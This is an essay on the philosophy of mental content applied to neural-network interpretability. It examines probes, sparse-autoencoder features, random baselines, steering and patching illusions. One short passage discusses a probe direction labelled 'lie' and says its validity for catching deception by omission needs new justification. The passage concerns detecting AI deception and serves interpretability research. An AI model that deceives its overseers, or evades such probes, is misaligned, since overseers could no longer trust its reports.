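In a reply to Neander, Egan said she was describing how cognitive scientists ascribe content, not offering a theory of what content ultimately is. Neander answered that, if so, she wasn't sure how much they still disagreed. Egan's reply works well for neurons, since a neuroscientist can use her own thoughts to describe a cell without first explaining how she has them. But Egan's later book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, extends her account to ordinary beliefs, and then the scientist's aims seem to need a gloss as well. Egan could say that those aims are real causes of what the scientist does, however we describe them. Orlandi similarly argues that if "she believes that it is raining" is only a gloss, we need to know why it picks out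 the state that makes her behave as if it were raining, and not one that makes her laugh uncontrollably.

### Can content be part of the theory?

Another objection is that scientists can't keep content out of the theory because they need it to find the vehicles. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something they already have in mind, such as a feature of a picture. As they revise their idea of the content, they may also change their minds about the vehicle, and decide that the timing of the firing matters rather than its rate. Probes are an especially clear case, since a researcher who starts with different labels will usually get a different direction. Egan can answer that labels guide the search without being part of what researchers discover. That distinction is fair, but it is harder to maintain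 if no one can say which direction is the vehicle without mentioning the label.

Heemskerk accepts Egan's standards for including content in a theory and argues that some research meets them. The theory must distinguish states partly by their content, so that a change in content would change the system or how it works. The content must also be determined by something other than a scientist's need to communicate. His example is a 2017 study of macaques by Chang and Tsao, who marked landmarks on pictures of 200 faces and derived 25 numbers for a face's shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the colour and texture of the skin. They found that each cell in the brain regions they studied responds to a projection of these 50 numbers onto its own preferred direction. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Both kinds compute the same function, so Heemskerk argues that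 the scientists distinguish them by content.

Egan could reply that the theory proper already includes what each kind of cell correlates with. Heemskerk answers that a cell correlates with too many things. A cell that responds to faces also correlates with hands, because faces and hands tend to occur together, but hands play no part in recognising a face. He limits content to what the system can detect and what its later parts can read. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signals respond to every rate above 50 as they do to 50. A researcher could use the neuron's firing rate to distinguish green from blue, but the rest of the brain couldn't.

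He proposes three principles for finding research in which content is part of the theory and not a gloss:

1. The researchers have a hypothesis about what the system itself can decode.
2. They describe the content in technical terms precise enough to test.
3. The representation serves an ability that involves the world outside the system.

Chang and Tsao define shape precisely, but they don't define "face", and Heemskerk concedes that "face" is only a gloss in their study. He also says that their hypothesis about how the brain decodes these cells needs more testing. His case best supports the claim that scientists have less freedom than the fusiform example suggests. Egan could accept that the limits he identifies are causal facts and still deny that they amount to content.

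By his principles, "dog" is a gloss on the dog unit for now. To change that, researchers would have to define "dog" well enough to vary dogs independently of pets, and propose how later layers read the unit. Under the third principle, a label about the topic of a passage may be better than one about dogs themselves, since the model's task is to predict text.

### Relying on a label

Suppose someone uses the dog unit to find passages about dogs in a new collection, which also contains 500 passages about cats. If "dog" is a gloss, the evidence about how the unit will behave there comes from the inputs researchers have tested and what they know about how the network computes the unit's activation, and the label adds nothing to it. The correlations in Egan's theory proper also hold only under normal conditions, which the new collection may not meet. So anyone who reuses the label needs to know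 what it was for and which inputs it was based on.

A fact about content wouldn't make the prediction safe either, because on a normative theory a state can represent dogs and still be wrong most of the time. The views differ on what follows if the unit fires on, say, 450 of the cat passages. If there is a fact about its content, either the label was wrong from the start or the network is misrepresenting cats as dogs, and researchers can try to find out which. On Egan's view, they can relabel the unit "household pet" or keep "dog" and count the cats as errors, depending on what they want to explain. Dennett's test more clearly favors "household pet", which captures the pattern better because it leaves only 50 exceptions to list, while "dog" leaves 450 new ones.

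This matters more for a direction labelled "lie". The label may be a good gloss for explaining a model's answers to a test set in which every falsehood is a lie. Using it to catch deception by omission is a new purpose, and by Egan's standards the label then needs a new justification.

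## When is a match between a unit and a concept an accident of the data?

On all the theories described so far, a chance match with a concept is not enough to give a unit its content. So before asking whether a unit that fires on dogs represents them, a researcher has to answer the statistical question of whether some unit would have matched the labels this well even if nothing in the network had anything to do with dogs.

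### How good a match luck can produce

Suppose a direction has no connection with dogs. Over n labelled passages, the correlation between the labels and the projection onto this direction will still rarely be exactly zero. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.07 for 200 passages, so someone who tests a single direction is unlikely to see a correlation above 0.2. But researchers usually search many directions and report the best. If m directions vary independently, the largest correlation that luck will produce among them is about

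> √(2 ln m / n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a million directions and 200 passages, this is 0.37, which could easily pass for a modest discovery. With 10,000 passages it is only 0.05. The formula slightly overstates the expected value, but it shows what matters most. Searching a billion directions instead of a million raises 0.37 only to 0.46, whereas using 50 times as many passages divides it by seven.

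The dog unit passes this test easily. Its firing has a correlation of 0.89 with the dog passages. If a million units each fired on 500 passages at random, even the best of them would fire on only about 50 dog passages.

The formula is less reliable for units that rarely fire, which include most sparse-autoencoder features. Suppose two of 200 passages are about dogs, and each of a million features fires on two passages at random. On average, one feature in 19,900 will fire on exactly the two dog passages, so we should expect about 50 perfect matches, although by the formula no correlation should be much above 0.37. A safer method is to shuffle the labels among the passages, search all the features again, and record the best match. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how good the best match tends to be by chance. Each repetition has to include the whole search, because shuffling the labels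 for only the best-matching feature doesn't account for its having been selected from a million.

### Fitting a direction to the labels

The danger is greater with a probe, because training chooses a direction to fit the labels. Suppose each activation vector has 4,096 entries and a researcher has labelled 4,000 passages. A linear probe has one weight per entry, so reproducing the labels exactly means solving 4,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the vectors are in general position, which here means that none is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every possible labelling, even one chosen by coin tosses. With about 8,200 vectors, a linear probe can still separate them perfectly for half of all possible labellings. A perfect score on the training passages is therefore no evidence that the network's activity is related to the labels.

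A probe trained on coin-toss labels does no better than chance on new passages, since nothing in the activations predicts the new tosses. But a probe can do well on new passages just by memorising a label for each word, as John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random tag and kept the tag the same wherever the word occurred. The network can't have learned these tags, but a probe can predict them in new sentences if it can identify each word and has memorised its tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

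"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using both real tags and a control task that assigns each word an arbitrary tag. At one layer, a linear probe scored about 97% on the real task and 71% on the control task. A probe with an extra layer also scored about 97% on the real task, but 93% on the control task. The second probe's success is much weaker evidence that ELMo distinguishes nouns from verbs, because that probe can learn arbitrary tags almost as well. It may not have memorised the real tags, but its accuracy can't rule that out.

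A probe for dogs could succeed by learning a list of words such as "puppy", "spaniel" and "kennel". One check is to leave some of those words out of the training data and test the probe on them. If a probe trained on passages about spaniels and poodles also works on passages about terriers, a memorised list is a less plausible explanation.

### Concepts in a network that has learned nothing

Another baseline keeps the labels but removes the learning from the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with versions of these models that had random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance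 of each set of trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, and randomised everything else. A third version was Pythia before any training. As a control, they also ran the trained models with a fresh random vector for every token, so two occurrences of "small" had unrelated vectors.

A large language model explained 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, based on each feature's strongest examples. It then used each explanation to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in other texts. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained network, and only the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

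In the untrained network, one feature fired on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, running shoes and equipment for medical students. In a randomised network, another fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic label described nouns for people or things that have authority over something, which shows that a labelling model can attribute a concept to a feature that responds only to a spelling.

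The "trainers" feature would presumably fire on "trainers" in new text as well, because even random weights turn the same token into similar activations each time. So these matches are not luck in the sense of the previous calculations. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, with only a few of many possible elements present at a time, and that random layers preserve this sparse structure or even add to it. Their experiments with small artificial networks gave some support to both ideas. Either way, the network didn't have to learn anything for the feature to get a good score. Dretske could say that the feature carries information about the token, but on a teleosemantic theory it has no content, because no training or selection gave it a function.

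Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish the trained models from the random ones with a different measurement, how widely each feature's firing was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while features in the random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their explanations well. A dog unit that fires on "spaniel", "kennel" and "wagged its tail" is therefore more likely to have come from learning than one that fires only on "dog".

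Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that explanation scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The first result is consistent with the wider gap in small Pythia models. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare on the board the way most words are rare in text, so a random network may not pass it on in a form that an autoencoder can find. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of language models, and they don't claim that the features of trained models are meaningless. They conclude that a good average score isn't enough to show that a feature reflects something the network learned.

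Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion by keeping the trained language models and randomising part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder learns both when each feature fires and which direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. They froze either the firing rule or the directions at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of how well individual features matched known concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing what the model knows.

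The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, it could do this and still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target, far more than chance would give. So these autoencoders could have learned a good deal about the network. The versions with fully frozen parts don't have this problem, although training could still adjust whatever the researchers hadn't frozen.

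The same researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, so that they could check the autoencoders' features against the true ones. In a realistic setting where some directions were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the true directions and the best found 43%, yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. A set of features can thus reconstruct a network's activity fairly well without being the set that produced it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that separately trained autoencoders can find different individual features even when the larger spaces those features occupy are reproducible. A dog feature that appears in one training run but not the next may therefore depend as much on how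 the autoencoder was trained as on the network it was trained on.

### When different models agree

If separate models arrived at the same arrangement of concepts, it would be harder to dismiss that arrangement as an accident of one dataset or training run. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the activations of more capable models are arranged in increasingly similar ways, even when one model processes images and another processes text, because the models are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

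Larger models can look more alike by chance, though. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. One is width, the number of entries d in an activation vector. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' patterns of similarity across a set of n inputs. Its average is above zero even for unrelated activations, and grows with d/n, which was as high as 8 in their comparisons. The other is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With M pairs of layers, the most that chance should add to the best score grows with √(log M), as in the search for a dog direction.

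They dealt with both problems by shuffling. They used 1,024 pictures with captions and 204 pairs of models, each consisting of a vision model and a language model. For each pair, they compared the two models' activations across all layers and kept the highest similarity. They then repeatedly paired the pictures with the wrong captions and did the whole comparison again, which gave a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled results exceeded. If s is the real score and 1 is the maximum, the corrected score is

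> (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is no higher than τ.

For instance, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Before the correction, the CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Another measure takes the ten inputs closest to a given input in each model and counts how many the two models have in common. By chance, the models would share only about 1% of these neighbours (10 in 1,023), however wide the models are. This measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. As capability increased, the models shared more neighbours, but the distances between neighbours did not become more similar.

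Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods, though the reverse doesn't follow. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the disagreement by ordering similarity measures by how much agreement they require. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree in the most demanding sense, but the evidence for it came from measuring shared neighbours, which is among the least demanding tests.

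Landau and Keren use the correction to argue against the claim that models are converging on reality. They say it shows that larger models have more spurious correlations between activations and target properties. This is loose, because Gröger and colleagues compared models with each other, not with properties such as being a dog. The claim about properties is still plausible, since a wider model gives researchers more directions to search. But Landau and Keren also present the result as a practical consequence of the disjunction problem, and that seems wrong. A cow at night causes the "horse" state because it looks like a horse, so a correction based on shuffling would not remove that connection.

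Their main argument doesn't depend on the statistics. Suppose a vision model and a language model both put the same pictures and captions of dogs close together. The models might be grouping these by the presence of a dog, or by the park where most of the dogs happen to be. Shuffling can show that the agreement is real, but not which explanation is right, because both would produce the same agreement.

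### Changing the data

No test that draws more examples of the same kind will expose a confound like the park. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model, and asked people to look for patterns. People often found a clear theme in the sentences from one dataset, but the same neuron's strongest sentences in another dataset could have a quite different theme. The same thing happened with directions that combined many neurons. This was partly because each dataset contains only a narrow range of possible sentences, so its strongest examples may resemble each other in ways that don't affect the neuron's activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Huang and colleagues later found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident explanations of neurons.

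In the dog unit's original corpus, every dog was a household pet and there were no other pets. Suppose we add 100 passages about house cats and 100 about wild dogs, and the unit fires on 85 of the cat passages and 10 of the wild dog passages. It now fires on 595 passages in total.

| Label | Passages it fits | Of these, unit fires on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 600 | 460 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
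| Household pet | 600 | 535 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Any dog or house cat | 700 | 545 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

"Dog" and "household pet" had identical scores before, and 200 well-chosen passages have separated them.

The scores in the table depend partly on how many passages of each kind we chose to add. With 1,000 passages about wild dogs and the same rate of firing, the recall of "dog" would fall to 0.37, though the unit would be the same. The rate of firing for each kind of passage is more informative. It is 90% for pet dogs, 85% for house cats, 10% for wild dogs and about 0.5% for everything else. These rates favour "household pet", but that label doesn't explain why the unit is about 20 times as likely to fire on a passage about wild dogs as on one about tax or football. Perhaps it responds to words like "bark" and "fur", which are more common in passages about pets.

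Several other labels still fit the data. "Pet dog or house cat" fits the same passages as "household pet", because the corpus still has no hamsters or goldfish. The unit might respond to furry pets, to animals that live indoors, or to the vets, leads and food bowls that people mention when they write about pets. Passages about goldfish would test the first possibility, and passages about a farm dog that sleeps in a barn would test the second. To test the third, we could write one passage about someone stroking a cat, with no mention of equipment, and another about a vet's holiday, with no mention of animals.

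Each test rules out some rival labels, but we can always invent a more complicated one that fits every result so far, such as "household pet, except on passages nobody has tried yet". Researchers reasonably ignore such labels unless they have some reason to expect the exception. Someone could also keep the label "dog" by counting the 85 cats and the 90 missed wild dogs as errors, but these errors would follow a pattern that "household pet" predicts.

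### Falsehood, impossibility or oddness?

Researchers face the same choice with more abstract concepts, where the right contrasts are harder to think of. An exploratory study from August 2026 tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on statements that fail to be true in different ways. One set had five versions of a statement on each of 15 topics: a truth, an ordinary falsehood, an improbable claim, a nonsensical sentence and a claim that couldn't be true. If the topic were bachelors, the ordinary falsehood might be that all bachelors live in Norway, the nonsense that a bachelor is divisible by green, and the impossibility that some bachelors are married.

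When asked, the model called 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods contradictions, as if it didn't distinguish them from impossibilities, but its activations suggested that it did. A linear probe for truth separated impossible statements from true ones with an AUC of 0.93. The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random pair of statements, one of each kind, in the expected order, so 0.5 is chance. A researcher who had only these two kinds of statement would have had good reason to say that the probe detects falsehood. But its AUC for impossible statements against ordinary falsehoods was 0.20. A result so far below 0.5 suggests that the probe usually ranked the impossible statement as truer, which is strange if it measures how false a statement is.

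A separate probe for impossibility distinguished impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods with an AUC of 1.00 on topics outside its training set. It did best at the fifteenth layer, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of statement) of 0.97. The p-value was 0.018 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies it by the number of tests to account for running many of them. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of layer or a memorised list of topics, though 15 topics is a small sample.

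It is less clear that "impossibility" is the right label. The probe's direction partly overlapped with a direction for nonsense, though the two were distinguishable. Sparse-autoencoder features that responded to impossible statements also fired on nonsensical ones, but rarely on ordinary falsehoods. The author warns that this doesn't show that impossible statements are meaningless, and describes the findings as correlations from one small model. The model may group impossibility with nonsense because neither kind of statement could be true. Or it may respond to odd wording, since a bachelor is seldom described as married.

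Improbable claims help to rule out a general response to surprising content, but not a response to odd combinations of words. A false equation such as "7 × 8 = 54" would be a better test, because it is impossible but looks like any other line of arithmetic. Odd but true sentences, such as "wombats produce cube-shaped droppings", would also help. If the probe responds to the wombat sentence but not to the equation, "impossibility" is the wrong label, even though it fitted every statement in the original test.

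## Does the network use the information that can be read from it?

Even if the probe for impossibility passed the tests with the equation and the wombats, Gemma's later layers might not use what the probe detects. A probe is not part of the network, so its success shows only that a property is decodable, meaning that someone with the right tool can read it from the activations.

Philosophers disagree about whether a state must be used to count as a representation. On the permissive notion common in machine learning, a network represents any property that can be decoded from it, as long as the dependence isn't spurious. Dretske's 1981 definition doesn't mention use either, but by the late 1980s he required that something in the system use the state, as Millikan, Ramsey, Shea and Williams do. Use is also one of the criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for language models,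 and one of five principles that Hu and colleagues recommend to interpretability researchers concerns use.

### A unit that nothing reads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and combines them into an output y:

> (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)
>
> y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

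Suppose x is 1 if a passage is about dogs and 0 if it isn't. The first and third units then have the same value on every passage, so both match dogs perfectly. But the output gives the first unit a weight of zero, so setting that unit to 100 changes nothing, whereas setting the third unit to 0 makes the network treat every passage as not about dogs. We can't tell the two units apart by observing their values, however many passages we collect, so we have to look at their outgoing weights or intervene.

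Both units represent dogs on the permissive notion, but the first doesn't if representation requires the network to use the information. Someone who only wants to find passages about dogs could monitor either unit, but someone who wants to explain or change what the network does can ignore the first.

Large networks can contain many signals that have no effect on later computation. At one layer of GPT-2 Small, the feed-forward block computes 3,072 numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce only 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore don't affect anything later. A probe trained on all 3,072 numbers learns only which combinations predict its labels, so it may rely heavily on these dimensions.

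Two studies from 2021 showed that, in practice too, information can be decoded from networks that don't use it. In one, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense was no help with the decision. Probes could still recover the property from the networks' activations. Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with, so its presence was little evidence of what they had learned to do.

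Elazar and colleagues instead deleted properties such as part of speech from BERT and measured how much worse it became at predicting missing words. To delete a property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property. Deleting directions can worsen predictions whatever they represent, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. As Hu and colleagues summarise the result, a probe's accuracy did not necessarily track how much the model's behaviour depended on the property.

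Neither study shows that a network never uses the property in question. A network might encode tense during a task that doesn't require it and use it in another task.

### Two tests for a written explanation

Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined both what neurons respond to and what they do in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They sampled 300 of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, all of which had scored at least 0.8 in the original project and so were among its best.

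In the observational test, the researchers treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all and only the strings the explanation describes. To test the "all" part for an explanation such as "days of the week", another language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test the "only" part, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that made the neuron fire, and the language model judged whether each one fitted the explanation.

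On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fitted its explanation, and 50% of the strings that made it fire fitted the explanation. (As defined for the dog unit, these are a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the explanation as predicting the neuron.) The "days of the week" neuron fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Explanations paired with random neurons did far worse, so the original explanations had some value. But among these 300, an explanation's original score was almost uncorrelated (−0.1) with how well it did on the new test.

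The original scores could miss such errors because each was based on only ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random texts seldom contain "2001", so the explanation will usually get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't fire on "2001".

The second test intervened on the neurons. A model that can do simple sums completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. We can replace some of its neurons' values with the ones they had when the prompt said 2000. If the model uses those neurons to get the year, it should now write 2001. Huang and colleagues used such tasks for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places, such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. They scored each set of neurons by how often the swap produced the expected answer.

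They chose the neurons at random, by GPT-4's confidence that they stood for the concept, or by how closely their firing correlated with the relevant words. Choosing by GPT-4's confidence worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it worked better. Choosing by correlation worked much better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect.

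This is a bad result for the explanations but a surprisingly good one for correlation, which did help to find neurons that the model uses. The comparison gives correlation some advantage, because the researchers measured it on the same sort of text used in the tasks. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer, but one neuron among hundreds can contribute to an answer without being able to reverse it.

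Huang and colleagues also point out that two neurons with the same label may have different functions. One in the first layer might detect a number, while one in a middle layer might help compare two numbers. GPT-4 could reasonably describe both as responding to "numerical values", and only an experiment on what the neurons do would reveal the difference.

### Black or white, mine or yours

Several contents may explain equally well how a network uses a unit. In 2022, for example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello. The model received a list of moves, such as "D3, C5", and had to predict a legal next move. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a grid. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and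 the trapped discs then change colour. To predict legal moves, it therefore helps to track what is on each square.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with an extra layer got nearly every square right. A probe with an extra layer can do much of the computation itself, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and then let the rest of the network run. The network then predicted mostly moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is strong evidence that the network uses information about the board.

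In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well after all if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then

> m = c × t

is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". To recover the colour from m, a probe has to calculate m × t. A linear probe can add m and t, but it can't multiply them. And because the two players take turns, a disc that is "mine" is about as often white as black, so m alone is no guide to colour. The extra layer in the first probes could do the multiplication. Colour was decodable, but partly because of what the probe did.

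We can't tell from Li's interventions which pair of labels is right. On any particular move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning one of "my" discs into one of "yours" (or the reverse), so both descriptions predict the same new legal moves. To separate them, we have to compare the same intervention on different turns. Nanda and colleagues could change who owned a disc by pushing the activations along a single direction, whichever player was about to move. A push towards "yours" has the effect of turning a black disc white on Black's turn and a white disc black on White's turn. "Mine or yours" therefore describes the direction consistently, whereas the colour it produces depends on whose turn it is.

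The causal, contextual and normative theories can all use this result. On Shea's account, for instance, "mine" is the better content because the rule for legal moves depends on who owns each disc. Colour explains the network's success only together with whose turn it is. But some alternatives to "mine" remain. A disc is "mine" exactly when it has the same colour as the next disc to be placed, so no legal game could separate those two properties. An experiment can favour one content over another only if the two contents would lead the network to behave differently in some case.

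### Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers can also turn a unit up to show that it affects behaviour. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use it as their main example of a feature that works like a concept. The feature fires on descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and on pictures. It may fire weakly for similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks, but it fires most strongly only for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is evidence against labelling it "bridge" or "famous landmark".

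Beckmann and Queloz accept that this match is not enough for representation, because any model that predicts text efficiently will have internal states that correlate with what the text is about. They therefore turn to an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model ordinarily answered that it had none. With the feature fixed, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and kept bringing other conversations back to the bridge.

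They conclude that the feature is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits". The experiment shows that it is a lever. It also supports the label, because the feature makes the model write about the same bridge that makes it fire, which would be an odd coincidence if the feature had nothing to do with the bridge. But it is weaker evidence that the model exploits the feature in ordinary use. At ten times its maximum, the feature sends later layers a signal that they never normally receive, and they may not respond as they do at normal values. A better test of ordinary use would be to delete the feature and ask the model what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called. If it answered as well as before, it must be able to get the name without the feature.

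### When an intervention misleads

Interventions within the normal range can mislead too. In the small network with three hidden units, the second unit is always 0, but it would affect the output if it weren't. Makelov and colleagues call such a unit dormant. They consider the direction that combines it equally with the first unit, which nothing reads:

> v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0)

Suppose we run the network on a passage that isn't about dogs, so that the hidden values are (0, 0, 0). We then patch in the projection onto v from a passage about dogs, where the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). That projection is 1/√2, so the patched values are (½, ½, 0) and the output is 2 × ½ = 1. The network behaves as if the passage were about dogs, just as it would if we had patched the third unit. But the third unit, which ordinarily carries the signal, is still at 0. The projection differs between the two passages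 because the first unit does, and patching it in also activates the second unit, which produces the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal about which name came first, and that the feed-forward block at layer 8 contributes very little. An automatic search nevertheless found a direction in that block that seemed to carry the signal. Patching it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 47% on average. A reduction of that size would lower the odds from 33 to 1, which is typical for this task, to about 6 to 1.

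Two checks exposed the problem. When the researchers patched the whole block, the preference for the right name rose by 8%, so a single direction within the block seemed to do more than the block itself. When they removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read, its effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Patching this direction reduced the preference by 141%, so on average the model now preferred the wrong name. The reduction was still 128% after they removed the part of this direction that later layers can't read.

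In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed the search method, argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by Makelov's definition. They also attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The small network shows why the definition is open to dispute. The input sends x/√2 along v, and the output weights v by √2, so v passes on exactly x, as the third unit does. The contributions at right angles to v cancel out. Makelov and colleagues say that the labels are artificial in this example, because rotating the axes can make v the unit that carries the signal. They reply that in a real model, the same rotation would mix activations from different components. That seems a fair answer for the layer 8 block, but it means that whether a direction counts as an illusion depends on how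 we divide the network into parts.

Deleting a unit can also mislead researchers about its importance. Hu and colleagues report that after attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) are deleted, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. A unit that the network normally relies on may therefore seem unimportant. The opposite error, overestimating a unit's importance, is possible too. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to that region the bird recovers. Part of the immediate effect comes from the sudden disruption to other regions that receive its signals.

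An intervention without these faults may still leave a unit's role unclear. Removing a calculator's battery stops it from adding, but the battery doesn't represent numbers. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first say what they think a component does, and then predict which effects an intervention should and shouldn't have. The claim that the battery represents numbers would fail this test, because changing its voltage never turns the answer to 2 + 3 into the answer to 2 + 4.

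### Words that a model is ready to say

A large study from July 2026 made many predictions of this kind about Anthropic's Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that dispose a model to say a particular word. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

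> J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here h is a vector of activations, and the average also covers later positions in the text. Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. Moving the activations slightly along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The researchers could then list the words whose directions were most active at any given point.

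These directions come from effects rather than labelled examples, which is an advantage over an ordinary probe. But the effects are averages over other prompts, so the appearance of "spider" in the list on a new prompt doesn't show whether the model uses it there.

To find out, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the list at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" components and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that required an unstated step like this, swapping the unstated concept with a random one from the same category produced the new concept's answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

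Swapping the unstated step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model worked out the animal and then used it to find the number. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it included a bit of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment used the same swap with different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the network answer with China's capital, language or continent, depending on what the prompt asked for. A direction that merely promoted the word "Beijing" couldn't do that, so this is better evidence about content than one changed answer. But the method was far from reliable. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. It worked best for countries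 and worst for numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared their directions with ordinary probes for the unstated step. They split each probe's direction into a combination of a few word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers kept the relevant word directions at their original values. So most of what a probe picks up may have little to do with how the model gets its answer, even when the probe's direction as a whole has a causal effect.

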